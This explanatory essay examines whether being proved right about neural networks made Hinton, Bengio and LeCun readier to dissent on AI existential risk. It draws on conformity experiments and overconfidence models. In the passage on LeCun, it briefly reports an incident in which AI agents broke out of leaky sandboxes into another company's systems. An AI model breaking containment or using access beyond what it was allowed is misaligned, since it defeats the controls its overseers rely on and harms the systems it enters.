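# Did being proved right about neural networks make AI's pioneers readier to dissent on AI risk?

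## The three laureates, their early isolation and the question it raises

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. For decades they worked on neural networks, programs that loosely imitate the brain, while most of their field thought the approach hopeless. They were proved right in 2012 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize.

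Two of the three laureates, Hinton and Bengio, are now among the best-known scientists to warn of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Having held out against their whole field and won, they may have found it easier to do so a second time. LeCun's case counts against this explanation, because he backed the same unpopular approach and shared the same prize, yet dismisses the danger.

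### Neural networks and symbolic AI

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving more weight to those from stronger connections, and sends out its own signal if the total is high enough. The network learns by changing these strengths. In WBUR's radio interview *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton described the basic problem as knowing whether to raise or lower each one. The programmer writes only a short rule for making those changes. As the largest networks work through their data, they end up with trillions of connection strengths that nobody set by hand. Training networks with many layers of units is called deep learning, the name under which the approach revived after 2006.

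When Hinton started out, most researchers preferred symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in 1983, when few people outside the field had heard of him. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls that mainstream researchers wanted machines to reason much as a mathematician does, by putting a practical problem into formal notation and working through it. This was reasonable at the time, because logic looked like the right model of thought. Wright, like most people in AI, assumed that a machine could handle language only if a human had explained to it what the words meant. A neural network begins with random connection strengths and no such help, and critics doubted that it could ever learn anything complicated without a great deal of built-in structure. Hinton told WBUR that most people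 in AI and computer science "thought it was nonsense", but he was speaking after his approach had succeeded, and the historical record of the exclusion is more uneven.

### The 2012 contest

The result that changed researchers' minds came from a public competition with numerical scores. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million pictures that people sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of these pictures, in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each test picture and was marked wrong if none was correct. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) stresses that this format made rival methods directly comparable on an unprecedented scale, because every group trained on the same images and faced the same held-out test.

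The winning program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%. Two years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network now called AlexNet, which had an error rate of 16.4%. The organizers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists a University of Tokyo team next at 26.2% and an Oxford team at 27.0%. The Toronto group also submitted entries trained on additional ImageNet pictures from outside the contest set. Those entries had an error rate of 15.3%, which is the source of the 15% figure often given in popular accounts. The fair comparison uses only the contest data, on which AlexNet made about 37% fewer errors than the runner-up.

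Neural networks then came to dominate the competition. The winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% error rate of a trained human on the same task. It reached 2.25% in 2017, and the organizers retired the classification track because entries had little room left to improve.

For the three laureates, vindication means public proof that a view most of the field rejected was right. Hinton's group built the winning 2012 entry, but its success also vindicated Bengio and LeCun. Bengio had spent his career on the same approach, and the network's design descended from LeCun's work on image recognition in the late 1980s.

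### Where the three stand in late 2026

Hinton worked for Google from 2013 to 2023, is now professor emeritus at Toronto, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that in September 2026 he put the risk of AI causing catastrophic harm at 10 to 20% and called this more a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. The range predates that interview, and reports have tied it to different events. In April 2025 TechSpot reported it as the chance that AI eventually takes control away from humans. In October 2026 the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika reported it as the chance of human extinction over the coming decades. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that when Hinton was asked on the BBC about a chance above 10% that AI kills everyone, potentially within ten years, he said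 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody really knows how to make one.

The figure is too imprecise for detailed calculation, because catastrophic harm, loss of control and extinction are different outcomes. Hinton doesn't use it that way. He compares it to hearing that a bus has a 10% chance of crashing, which would be enough to stop anyone boarding. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objects that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist gives it, and he is right that no method produced this one. But Huang himself puts the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at zero. Hinton replies, in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), that nobody can calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, which leaves no basis for Huang's confidence either. In practice, Hinton wants companies to slow down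 and to prove to an independent authority, modelled on the American drug regulator, that a new system does more good than harm before they release it. He does not regard himself as a doomer, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, though the title comes from his own remark that this might turn out to be true.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks to which about 100 experts contribute, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. He has gone further than Hinton in telling individual colleagues what to do. His essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), published on October 8, urges safety-minded researchers whom he trained or who learned from his work to quit the companies that build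 the most capable models. He argues that safety work inside these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, since it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of releasing the next model. He grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. He writes that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable, so his argument does not rest on a probability. In late November he said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that the urgent task is to stop the advance toward systems that their makers are not sure how to control.

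Neither man held these views for most of his career. According to TRT World, Hinton said in May 2023 that until very recently he had thought the danger was a long way off. Bengio admits in his essay that he played down colleagues' warnings for years.

LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, seven of them as chief AI scientist, and then founded AMI Labs. He told a Fortune reporter in the autumn of 2026 that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, calls him the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. Her headline applies "zero concerns" to human extinction, but in the body of the article the phrase refers to a run of recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. LeCun thinks such incidents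 are entirely preventable. In his account, the agents did what people had asked, and the sandboxes (the sealed-off environments that should have contained them) were leaky and badly designed.

De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that LeCun fears regulatory capture more than extinction. In his view, dominant companies would use alarm about AI to obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors. His position rests on a technical judgment that large language models, the text-predicting networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, will give way to a different kind of AI.

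### Two versions of the hypothesis

The idea that the laureates' past explains their present views on AI risk has two versions. In the alarm version, being excluded and then proved right made the pioneers more likely to warn about AI. In the independence version, it made them more likely to defy their peers, whether or not that meant warning about AI.

LeCun is a counterexample to the alarm version as a general rule, because he was excluded and then vindicated but did not become alarmed. Two out of three is a majority, but it is very weak evidence even for a tendency. Suppose that an eminent AI researcher has a probability *p* of becoming alarmed, regardless of history. The probability that at least two out of three such people become alarmed is then 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. This is one half if *p* is one half, and still about 0.22 if *p* is only 0.3, so a majority like the one among the laureates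 would occur by chance more than one time in five. The formula also assumes that the three made up their minds independently. They are long-standing collaborators, and Bengio described himself in May 2023 as "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. Friends who influence one another agree more often than strangers do, which makes the two-to-one split toward alarm even weaker evidence.

The independence version of the hypothesis fits LeCun, who has broken publicly with his two oldest allies in the field and with the heads of leading AI companies. But it would have fit the opposite outcome equally well. If LeCun had joined the warnings while he was at Meta, that would also have counted as defiance, of his employer and much of his industry. The hypothesis explains nothing if any position a person takes can count as independence.

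Part of the remedy is to define dissent as publicly holding a view that a named group of one's peers rejects. Who counts as a dissenter depends on the group. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all backed calls to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and Bengio remarks that two of them, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own. Relative to those executives, LeCun is the dissenter and Bengio's warning is close to the common view, though his call for their staff to walk out is not. Hinton is the dissenter if the comparison is with Huang. Anyone testing the independence version therefore has to name the group before looking at the answers.

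If the independence version is true, vindicated outsiders should defer to the majority less often than colleagues of similar age and standing who never spent years in the minority. One could test this by listing questions on which AI researchers have a clear majority view and counting how often each researcher publicly departs from it. If both groups depart equally often, the independence version is false.

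The hypothesis also needs a stated scope, as one of LeCun's remarks shows. In April 2026 he attacked Amodei's forecast that AI would destroy a large share of entry-level office jobs. In a post quoted in Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*, he wrote that people should listen on this subject to economists who have spent their careers on it, not to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton or himself. LeCun, a vindicated outsider, was emphatically deferring to the experts of another discipline. His post counts against the claim that vindication makes people distrust expert opinion in general, but not against the narrower claim that it makes them distrust expert opinion in their own field.

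The independence version also rules out an ordinary spread of opinion. People who make up their minds without much regard for their colleagues should end up further apart than people who drift toward a consensus. Let *m* be the average estimate of existential risk among AI researchers as a whole, and let *μ* be the average among vindicated outsiders. How far the outsiders stand from the rest of the field then splits into two parts:

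average of (estimate − *m*)² = variance among the outsiders + (*μ* − *m*)²

The alarm version is the claim that *μ* lies above *m*, so it concerns the last term. The independence version is the claim that the variance is greater than the variance among other researchers. Either can be true without the other. If a group of outsiders all gave the same high figure, that would support the alarm version but count against the independence version, even though every one of them disagreed with the field.

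The laureates' estimates of AI risk look widely spread. Hinton's is 10 to 20%, LeCun's is near zero, and Bengio declines to rest his case on a figure. Whether that spread is unusual depends on how much other AI researchers differ, and three people are too few to measure variance reliably. Even if a larger group showed a real difference, that alone would not prove that vindication caused it. The researchers who stayed with neural networks until 2012 may simply have been stubborn to begin with.

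## The case that being proved right taught them to trust themselves over their field

Even if the laureates were stubborn to begin with, being proved right may have made them more so. It gave them a reason to doubt their field's next consensus, and they already had decades of practice in working without approval.

Journalists often hint at this explanation, but hardly anyone has argued for it. The most direct version is the headline of a Wall Street Journal profile of LeCun, "He's Been Right About AI for 40 Years. Now He Thinks Everyone Is Wrong" (reproduced by Climateer Investing, 2025). But the profile is about his rejection of large language models, not existential risk. In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that LeCun has not been right about everything and is far from alone in many of his current criticisms.

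Writers on Hinton more often use his past to explain why people should listen to him than to explain why he spoke out. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, host Brooke Gladstone says his warnings "hit differently" because he has worked on neural networks since the 1970s. A forum post, *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, considers how far the three men's record should sway opinion on AI safety. Neither explains why Hinton was willing to give the warnings. Wright contrasts the "maverick" he met in 1983 with the "somber sage" of today, but he attributes the change to what the technology turned out to do. The causal argument therefore has to come mostly from psychology and economics.

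### Three things that success could change

Suppose that a researcher has evidence of strength *x* for a disputed claim, and that the field's opinion counts against the claim with strength *y*. A simple rule is that the researcher dissents in public if

*ax* − *by* > *c*

where *a* is the weight the researcher gives to their own judgement, *b* is the weight they give to the field's, and *c* is the cost of ridicule. Exclusion followed by vindication could raise *a*, lower *b* or lower *c*. The three changes are easy to run together, but they would show up in different people.

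A rise in *a* is a gain in self-confidence. It requires that the person was personally right, and it should make them hold out against anyone who disagrees, including old allies. The effect should be strongest on questions close to the one they got right. LeCun's public disagreement with his two fellow laureates is what one would expect if all three had become surer of themselves.

A fall in *b* is a loss of trust in the field, and people can lose that trust without having been right themselves. A symbolic AI researcher who dismissed neural networks until 2012 also saw the consensus collapse, and should trust the next one less. If distrust of the field explains the dissent, these converts should now dissent about as often as the people who proved them wrong.

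A fall in *c* means that ridicule deters a person less. Someone whom colleagues have called foolish for thirty years knows what ridicule is like and has survived it. This would change what people say in public but not what they believe, so vindicated outsiders should answer an anonymous survey like everyone else and differ only in their public statements. Researchers who spent decades in a minority and were never proved right have had the same practice, so the effect doesn't require vindication. Vindication could even raise *c*, since a laureate has a reputation to lose.

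None of the three changes favours alarm. A self-confident researcher may warn about AI or dismiss the warnings, depending on which way their own evidence points, and the rule takes that as given. The psychology therefore supports the independence version of the hypothesis. The alarm version also requires that people who understand neural networks well tend to find them dangerous, but LeCun understands them as well as anyone and dismisses the warnings.

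### Experiments on success and conformity

The best evidence for the self-confidence mechanism comes from an old experiment on an optical illusion. A stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move, which psychologists call the autokinetic effect. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif used it to study how people form judgements when they have nothing to check them against. *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* explains that people who repeatedly estimate the movement alone each settle on a different range of answers, while people who first face the light as a group develop a common range.

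In 1950 Herbert Kelman added false feedback. After subjects had judged the light on their own, he told one group that most of their estimates were correct and another that most were wrong. Each subject then judged the light alongside a planted participant. Sherif and Harvey (1952), in *A Study in Ego Functioning*, report that this participant influenced the "success" group less than the "failure" group.

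The design matters more here than the size of the effect, because Kelman decided who would succeed. Unlike the researchers who stayed with neural networks, his subjects had not selected themselves into success, so the feedback itself produced the difference. But that difference could have arisen because success made people harder to sway or because failure made them easier to sway, and only the first would help to explain the laureates.

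Bernard Mausner found a similar pattern in 1954 with pairs of observers making visual judgements. He told some observers that they were mostly right and others that they were mostly wrong. When they then worked with a partner, the first group tended to keep to their estimates, while the second moved toward the partner's. In a companion experiment, observers who had seen their partner do well moved toward the partner's answers, while those who had seen the partner do badly did not. This second result is relevant to trust in the field because it concerns how people treat a source of opinion that has failed, though a single partner with a poor score is very different from an academic discipline.

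Finance provides evidence over a longer period, from professionals with real stakes. Stock analysts forecast companies' quarterly earnings, and each forecast can be compared with the consensus of other analysts and later with the result. In *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, Hilary and Menzly (2006) studied analysts who had been more accurate than the median over the previous four quarters. These analysts' next forecasts tended to be less accurate and further from the consensus. A return to average luck could explain some of the lost accuracy, but not the move away from their peers.

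Gilles Hilary and Charles Hsu found a similar pattern among company managers who forecast their own firms' earnings, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2012). After a run of accurate forecasts, managers were more likely to make a less accurate one. Hilary and Hsu think these managers credited too much of their success to ability and too little to luck, and then gave private information too much weight relative to public signals, which corresponds to a rise in *a* relative to *b* in the rule above.

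### How a trader learns to be overconfident

The economists Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean modeled this logic in 2001 with a trader who does not know how good he is. Each period, he receives a private signal about an asset's value that is either genuine or pure noise. The signal is genuine with probability *H* if he is skilled and with a lower probability *L* if he is not. At the end of the period, the asset's value becomes public and he learns whether his signal was genuine.

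A rational trader uses these results to update the odds that he is skilled. Each success multiplies the odds by *H*/*L*, which is greater than one, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − *H*)/(1 − *L*), which is less than one. Gervais and Odean then add a single bias. The trader takes too much credit for success, so each success multiplies the odds by *γH*/*L*, with *γ* greater than one. He treats failures correctly. If his initial probability of being skilled is *φ*, then after *s* successes in *t* periods

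odds of being skilled = [*φ*/(1 − *φ*)] × (*γH*/*L*)^*s* × [(1 − *H*)/(1 − *L*)]^(*t* − *s*)

Suppose that *H* is 0.6, *L* is 0.4 and the trader begins with even odds of being skilled. After five successes and five failures, a rational trader still thinks there is a 50% chance that he is skilled. With *γ* at 1.2, the biased trader's odds are 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 to 1, so the same mediocre record leaves him 71% sure that he is skilled. He then trades too aggressively on his own signals and earns less than he should.

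Experience usually corrects the mistake, because a mildly biased trader eventually learns his true ability as his failures accumulate. Overconfidence therefore tends to be greatest early in a career and after a run of successes. But a strongly biased trader may never learn. With the numbers above, an unskilled trader whose *γ* is greater than about 1.22 becomes more and more convinced that he is skilled, however long he trades.

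In the model, even a rational trader, with *γ* equal to one, becomes more confident after a success. The hypothesis therefore doesn't require the laureates to be biased, though whether their confidence is justified is a separate question. The model also depends on frequent results to correct misplaced confidence. An analyst gets results every quarter, while someone who bets on an unpopular research programme may get only one in a lifetime. How much that result should count depends on the ratio *H*/*L*, which is how much more likely a person of good judgement is to win such a bet than a person of poor judgement. One success is strong evidence of good judgement if hardly anyone wins by luck, but weak evidence if so many people back unpopular ideas that a few are bound to win.

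### From a point of light to a forecast about AI

The obvious objection is that a laboratory judgement takes a few seconds and has a right answer, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will escape human control. Bengio himself writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that people have never dealt with machines more intelligent than they are, so there are no statistics on what is safe.

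This objection is weaker against Kelman's experiment than it looks. The light never moved, so every estimate of its movement was wrong and the feedback was invented. That feedback still made the two groups differ in how much the planted participant influenced them, though neither group could check its later answers. The lack of a checkable answer may even help confidence last, because in Gervais and Odean's model only failures reduce a trader's overconfidence, and a forecast cannot be proved wrong until someone can check it.

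A more serious difficulty is that the question changed. Kelman tested people on the same task at which they had supposedly succeeded, and Hilary and Menzly's analysts went on forecasting earnings. The laureates were right that neural networks could learn complicated things from data, but that success is only indirect evidence on whether a very capable network would obey its makers. People do not extend their confidence to every subject. LeCun, for example, defers to economists on jobs. The laureates may well regard AI risk as part of their own subject, but no experiment of this kind shows how far confidence spreads from one question to related ones.

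The studies also cover shorter gaps than the roughly ten years between the ImageNet result and Hinton and Bengio becoming alarmed. Kelman measured influence soon after giving his feedback, and the analysts' success was from the preceding year.

### What the three men say about their own confidence

Hinton's testimony supports the hypothesis best. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded in Stockholm during the week of the Nobel ceremony, he said that anyone working in a field like neural networks has to be confident they are right even when everybody else disagrees. He credited part of his own persistence to a childhood experience of being surrounded by people who, as he saw it, were plainly wrong. This is the same mechanism at an earlier stage, with one successful dissent preparing him for another. However, he was explaining why he stayed with neural networks,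 and did not extend the explanation to his warnings about AI. A few days later, in a television interview listed on the Nobel Prize's page *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he discussed how he was used to being the "only one in the room being right".

He had put it more strongly in 2017, when the computer scientist Andrew Ng interviewed him for an online course. Hinton advised students to read a little of the literature, look for something everybody seems to be doing wrong, and keep at it when people tell them it's no good. He argued that if your intuitions are good, you should follow them, and if they are bad, it doesn't matter what you do.

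The second half of that argument is wrong whenever a person with bad intuitions could do better by listening to others. The argument is still reasonable advice for a graduate student, because a failed project mostly wastes the student's own time and a field benefits from having a few people try unlikely things. It is much less reasonable as a guide to public warnings, where a mistake harms other people.

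Hinton also told Ng that if you think an idea is really good and others call it complete nonsense, you know you are onto something. Taken literally, this makes *b* negative, since the field's rejection counts in the idea's favour. He was probably half joking. In his later Nobel interview he was more careful, saying that most such ideas turn out to be wrong and that a researcher should keep going only until they have worked out why. But he still recommended ignoring what other people say, and said he was very good at it.

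The Ng interview also shows how a researcher's record of success can look better than it is. Hinton was then working on capsules, small groups of units that each represent an object, or part of one, together with its properties. He said that nobody else believed in the idea and that reviewers rejected all his papers on it, which was the state he was used to. Capsules never caught on, but an unpopular idea that goes nowhere is seldom declared a failure, so it need not spoil a researcher's record. Asked for his most contrarian view in MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), Hinton replied that his trouble was that his contrarian views became mainstream five years later. Anyone who remembers their dissents that way has good reason to expect the next one to succeed.

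One of Hinton's remarks counts against this hypothesis. In 2023 Scott Pelley of CBS News asked him when he had realised that he was right about neural networks and almost everyone else was wrong. Marcus quotes his answer in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*: "I always thought I was right." Marcus objects that Hinton is declaring victory too early, but his complaint is about how reliable chatbots are, while the old dispute was about whether neural networks could learn. If Hinton was always sure, he had little to learn about his own judgement from the 2012 result, though he could still have learned from it how little the field's opinion was worth.

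When Hinton argues that AI is dangerous, he usually argues from the technology. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* (CBS, 2025) covers his conversation with Brook Silva-Braga, broadcast that April. In it, he made two points that someone who had never been in a minority could also make. He compared AI to a tiger cub that its owners can't be sure will be safe when it grows up, and he said that companies should spend about a third of their computing power on safety research.

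LeCun talks about unpopularity as if he expects it. The Journal profile quotes him telling an audience at MIT in October 2025 that he had been "not making friends" in Silicon Valley, including at Meta, by predicting that within three to five years nobody sensible would use today's kind of language model. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes a Financial Times interview in which he used almost the same phrase before describing his reaction as a student to Noam Chomsky's debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget over how much of language is inborn. This fits the idea that ridicule now bothers him less. But he describes no change in his view of AI risk that vindication could have caused. In a New York Times article reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2026), he says of the claim that AI systems are intrinsically dangerous, "I have never believed in this."

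LeCun also tells the story of the breakthrough in a way that doesn't encourage distrust of the field. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he recalls trying with Hinton and Bengio to revive interest in neural networks, and being struck by how fast people then adopted them. He says that within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, practically every speech recognition system on mobile phones used it. One could conclude from these events that a consensus is often wrong, or that engineers quickly abandon a wrong consensus once they see something that works. Someone who drew the second conclusion would have no reason to trust the field less.

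Bengio's account fits the hypothesis least well, because for most of the time that he held an unpopular view, he was among people who shared it. He told ACM (2024), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, that when he started graduate work in the mid-1980s, neither his supervisor nor anyone else at his university was really interested in neural networks. But he began going to specialist conferences in about 1987, met LeCun and later Hinton, and says his loneliness ended very quickly.

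Bengio begins his explanation of why he changed his mind about AI risk by saying he had been wrong. Until 2023, he writes, he accepted the arguments most of the AI community used to set such risks aside, chiefly that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI and understood its reasoning, but still believed that AI research was on a good course. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also writes that it was painful to think of his grandchild, then 20 months old, and of the great harm his life's work might do. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he also dates his change of mind to ChatGPT, when he saw that AI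 was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had expected.

Bengio never offers his earlier success in the essay as a reason to trust himself now. He asks researchers on both sides to accept that they may be mistaken and to combine all the views consistent with facts and logic, including those they reject, which means giving other people's judgement more weight. People often misjudge what has shaped their confidence, so the success of neural networks may have made it easier for him to break with his colleagues without his noticing. By his own account, though, he had shared his field's view of the danger and then decided that both he and the field had been wrong.

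## The case that they were independent-minded from the start

In the laboratory work on conformity, experimenters assigned subjects to succeed, whereas Hinton, Bengio and LeCun chose to work on neural networks. People who choose an unpopular approach and keep to it may already have been unusually willing to disagree with colleagues. If so, exclusion selected for independent people rather than making them independent.

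### How a field can fill with dissenters when nobody changes

Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 young researchers take up neural networks, and 200 of them are independent-minded, meaning they will readily hold a view their colleagues reject. When the approach falls out of favour, half of the independent-minded researchers stay, but only 5% of the other 800 do. That leaves 100 independent-minded researchers and 40 others, so the independent-minded share has risen from 20% to 71%. Anyone who met the researchers who stayed might conclude that years of rejection had made them stubborn, even though none of them had changed. This is called a selection effect, because the pattern comes from who stayed in the group.

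The general rule is

odds among survivors = odds among entrants × (*s*ᵢ / *s*ₒ)

where *s*ᵢ is the share of independent-minded people who stay and *s*ₒ is the share of the others who do. In the example, odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by 10 give 2.5 to 1. The result depends heavily on that ratio. If 25% of the others had stayed instead of 5%, the independent-minded would be only a third of the survivors.

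The formula doesn't include vindication. If neural networks had failed, the same 140 people would be just as obstinate, but journalists wouldn't be asking them about AI. So if the selection account is right, people who spent decades on unpopular ideas that never succeeded should be as ready to dissent as the laureates. Like the self-confidence explanation, the selection account supports only the independence version of the hypothesis.

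### Hinton's childhood

The main evidence that Hinton's independence came first is his Nobel interview of December 2024, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He describes two childhood experiences that he says helped him persist with neural networks. One was at the private Christian school his atheist parents sent him to from the age of seven, where the teachers and the other children all believed in God. He thought their belief was "just obvious nonsense", and as he grew older he found that other people thought so too.

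The second experience came when he was about nine and listened with his father to a radio programme about continental drift, the theory that the continents move. The climatologist Alfred Wegener had proposed it decades earlier, with plenty of evidence, such as matching fossils on different continents. Nearly all geologists called the theory rubbish and, Hinton says, kept it out of textbooks. They were wrong, and he considers this the closest parallel to what later happened to neural networks.

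He had told a fuller version eight years before the prize, in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ* (Maclean's, 2016). His father, an entomologist, believed in continental drift and took part in a debate about a water beetle that couldn't fly or travel far. Almost the same beetle lived on the north coasts of both Australia and New Guinea, which made sense only if the two had once been joined and New Guinea had since rotated. The geologists replied that beetles can't move continents. In this version his father takes part in the debate, whereas in the Nobel interview father and son are listening to the radio. Both accounts could be true, and they make the same point.

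At school Hinton was the dissenter himself, though nothing proved him right in public, as the ImageNet result later did. He was only a spectator to the dispute over continental drift, but even as a child he could learn from it that a whole scientific field can be wrong.

Neither story shows that he was born independent, since both describe a boy learning from experience. But if he had learned to distrust a majority by the late 1950s, he had less left to learn from the ImageNet result.

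### Six more months at Edinburgh

Hinton went to Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972 to work with Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an eminent chemist who had moved into neural networks. In a June 2024 interview about the history of AI at the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalls that Longuet-Higgins gave up on neural networks about when he arrived. Longuet-Higgins had come to believe that symbolic AI was right, partly because of a thesis by Terry Winograd, whose program could follow English instructions for moving simulated blocks. Longuet-Higgins spent years trying to persuade Hinton to switch too, and many of their meetings turned into shouting matches. Hinton kept promising to switch if he couldn't make neural networks work in six months, then asking for another six when the time was up. The *Curriculum Vitae* of Hinton (2024) dates his time at Edinburgh to 1972 to 1975 and his doctorate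 to 1978.

Other students told Hinton that neural networks were useless because they couldn't do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself as one of its own steps. Most of them programmed in a language built around recursion and thought it was the essence of intelligence. Hinton agreed that a network should be able to do it, so he built one that could. To draw a capital I, his program first drew a capital T, then had to return to the unfinished I and add a stroke across the bottom. The same units handled both letters, so he gave the network a short-term memory that could restore its earlier state. He presented this in his first talk to the research group, in 1973. He recalls that nobody understood why he would bother, since an ordinary program did recursion easily.

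This looks like strong evidence of an independent character, but Hinton now thinks he lasted as a graduate student only because his father, like Longuet-Higgins, was a Fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and getting rid of a fellow member's son would have been embarrassing. The dates fit, since *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Howard Everest Hinton FRS* (Powell and Harper, 1996) records the father's election in 1961. Hinton also had some support at Edinburgh. David Willshaw, a researcher there, believed in neural networks, and Steve Isard, who in effect became his second supervisor, suggested that he try them on a simpler problem, recognising handwritten characters.

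This kind of protection weakens the selection effect because it keeps people in a field whether or not they are independent-minded. Suppose that in the invented example, well-placed fathers and kind supervisors had kept 30% of the less independent researchers in the field, with the other figures unchanged. Then 240 of them would have remained alongside the 100 independent-minded researchers, who would make up only 29% of the survivors.

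### LeCun, Hinton and Chomsky

According to the Financial Times interview that Language Log quotes, LeCun read a book as an engineering student in Paris in the 1980s that was based on the debate between Chomsky, who argued that humans have an inbuilt capacity for language, and Piaget, who thought that most of it is learned. LeCun decided that Chomsky's claim "could not possibly be true", because people learn everything. He then went looking for researchers working on neural networks, which the newspaper describes as a taboo and practically dead field.

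If that description is right, LeCun is a clearer case of selection than someone who joined a popular field and stayed after it declined, because he knew what he was joining. But the description may be too strong. One commenter on Language Log points out that LeCun soon got a job at Bell Labs, and another calls "practically a dead field" an exaggeration. He also didn't need much independence to reject Chomsky, since he was agreeing with Piaget, who was at least as famous. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the post, thinks LeCun misunderstood Chomsky's position.

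Hinton had also rejected Chomsky's theory, which he says he always thought was "rubbish". Before going to Edinburgh, he was a research assistant on a study meant to test whether language is innate, for which small children wore radio microphones at home. He planned to spend his doctorate building a system called LUDWIG, short for Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar.

So before they did any research on neural networks, two of the three laureates were already convinced that language is learned. This suggests that the people who stayed in the field may have been those most certain that intelligence comes from learning, whether or not they were independent-minded in other disputes. Hinton told Maclean's that the brain has to work somehow and plainly doesn't work like an ordinary computer program, so learning seemed the only approach with any hope of success. Someone with that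 conviction could stay without being unusually independent, because the evidence would seem overwhelming. If that conviction kept people in the field, there is no reason to expect them to be unusually ready to dissent about AI risk.

### Stories told after success

Nearly all of this testimony dates from after 2012. A Nobel laureate who is asked which personal qualities matter in science is likely to look through his childhood for a story that fits. If neural networks had failed, the same childhood could have explained why he wouldn't listen to other people. Many children of atheists have also gone to religious schools without becoming dissident scientists. The story is evidence for selection only if such childhoods were more common among the researchers who stayed than among those who left.

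The three men's long commitment to neural networks can't settle the matter either. They are in the group because of it, so counting it as proof of independence would be circular. Better evidence would come from before 2012 and concern a subject other than neural networks.

Hinton's school story passes both tests. Anderson and Rosenfeld (1998) interviewed researchers about the history of the field in *Talking nets*, and the quotations page *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes what he told them about his upbringing: "I got Christianity at school and Stalinism at home." He called this good preparation for a scientist because he got used to the idea that at least half the people are completely wrong. He was telling the story at least fourteen years before the ImageNet result, although neural networks had already had one revival in the 1980s.

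The moral differs between the two versions, however. In 1998 it was that large numbers of people are wrong, and the joke was partly at his own family's expense. By 2024 the moral was that everyone around him was wrong and he was right. We would expect this change if success had made him trust his own judgement more, or at least changed how he remembered his childhood. But one joke and one interview answer are slight evidence of a change in character.

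Hinton also disagreed with his own allies in the 1980s. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that he was going to be an author of the PDP books, which helped revive neural networks. He withdrew just before publication because the books were mainly about backpropagation, which trains a network by passing its errors backward through the layers. Hinton thought this was a silly idea and preferred another method, the Boltzmann machine. Backpropagation became the basis of modern deep learning, and he now calls his withdrawal a mistake.

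This supports the view that he was independent long before 2012, but it also complicates his memory of having been sure all along. In Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, he says that in the 1990s the three of them "all knew" neural networks would ultimately be the answer. He may well have been sure of the general approach, but he had been confidently wrong about the method that made it work.

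LeCun gave his account of his student days in January 2026, so there is no early version to check it against. There is no comparable story about Bengio.

### Whether a lasting trait could explain a late warning

The selection account requires independence to last. Hinton was 24 when he went to Edinburgh and 75 when he began warning the public about AI. Psychologists who follow adults over time generally find that people roughly keep their rank on broad personality traits, though less closely over longer periods. Readiness to defy one's colleagues is a narrower trait, so this is only a rough guide. But the trait doesn't have to be very stable. Suppose the correlation between people's independence at 25 and at 75 is only 0.5. Someone two standard deviations above average at 25 would then be expected to be one above at 75, which is still higher than about 84% of people if the trait follows a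 bell curve.

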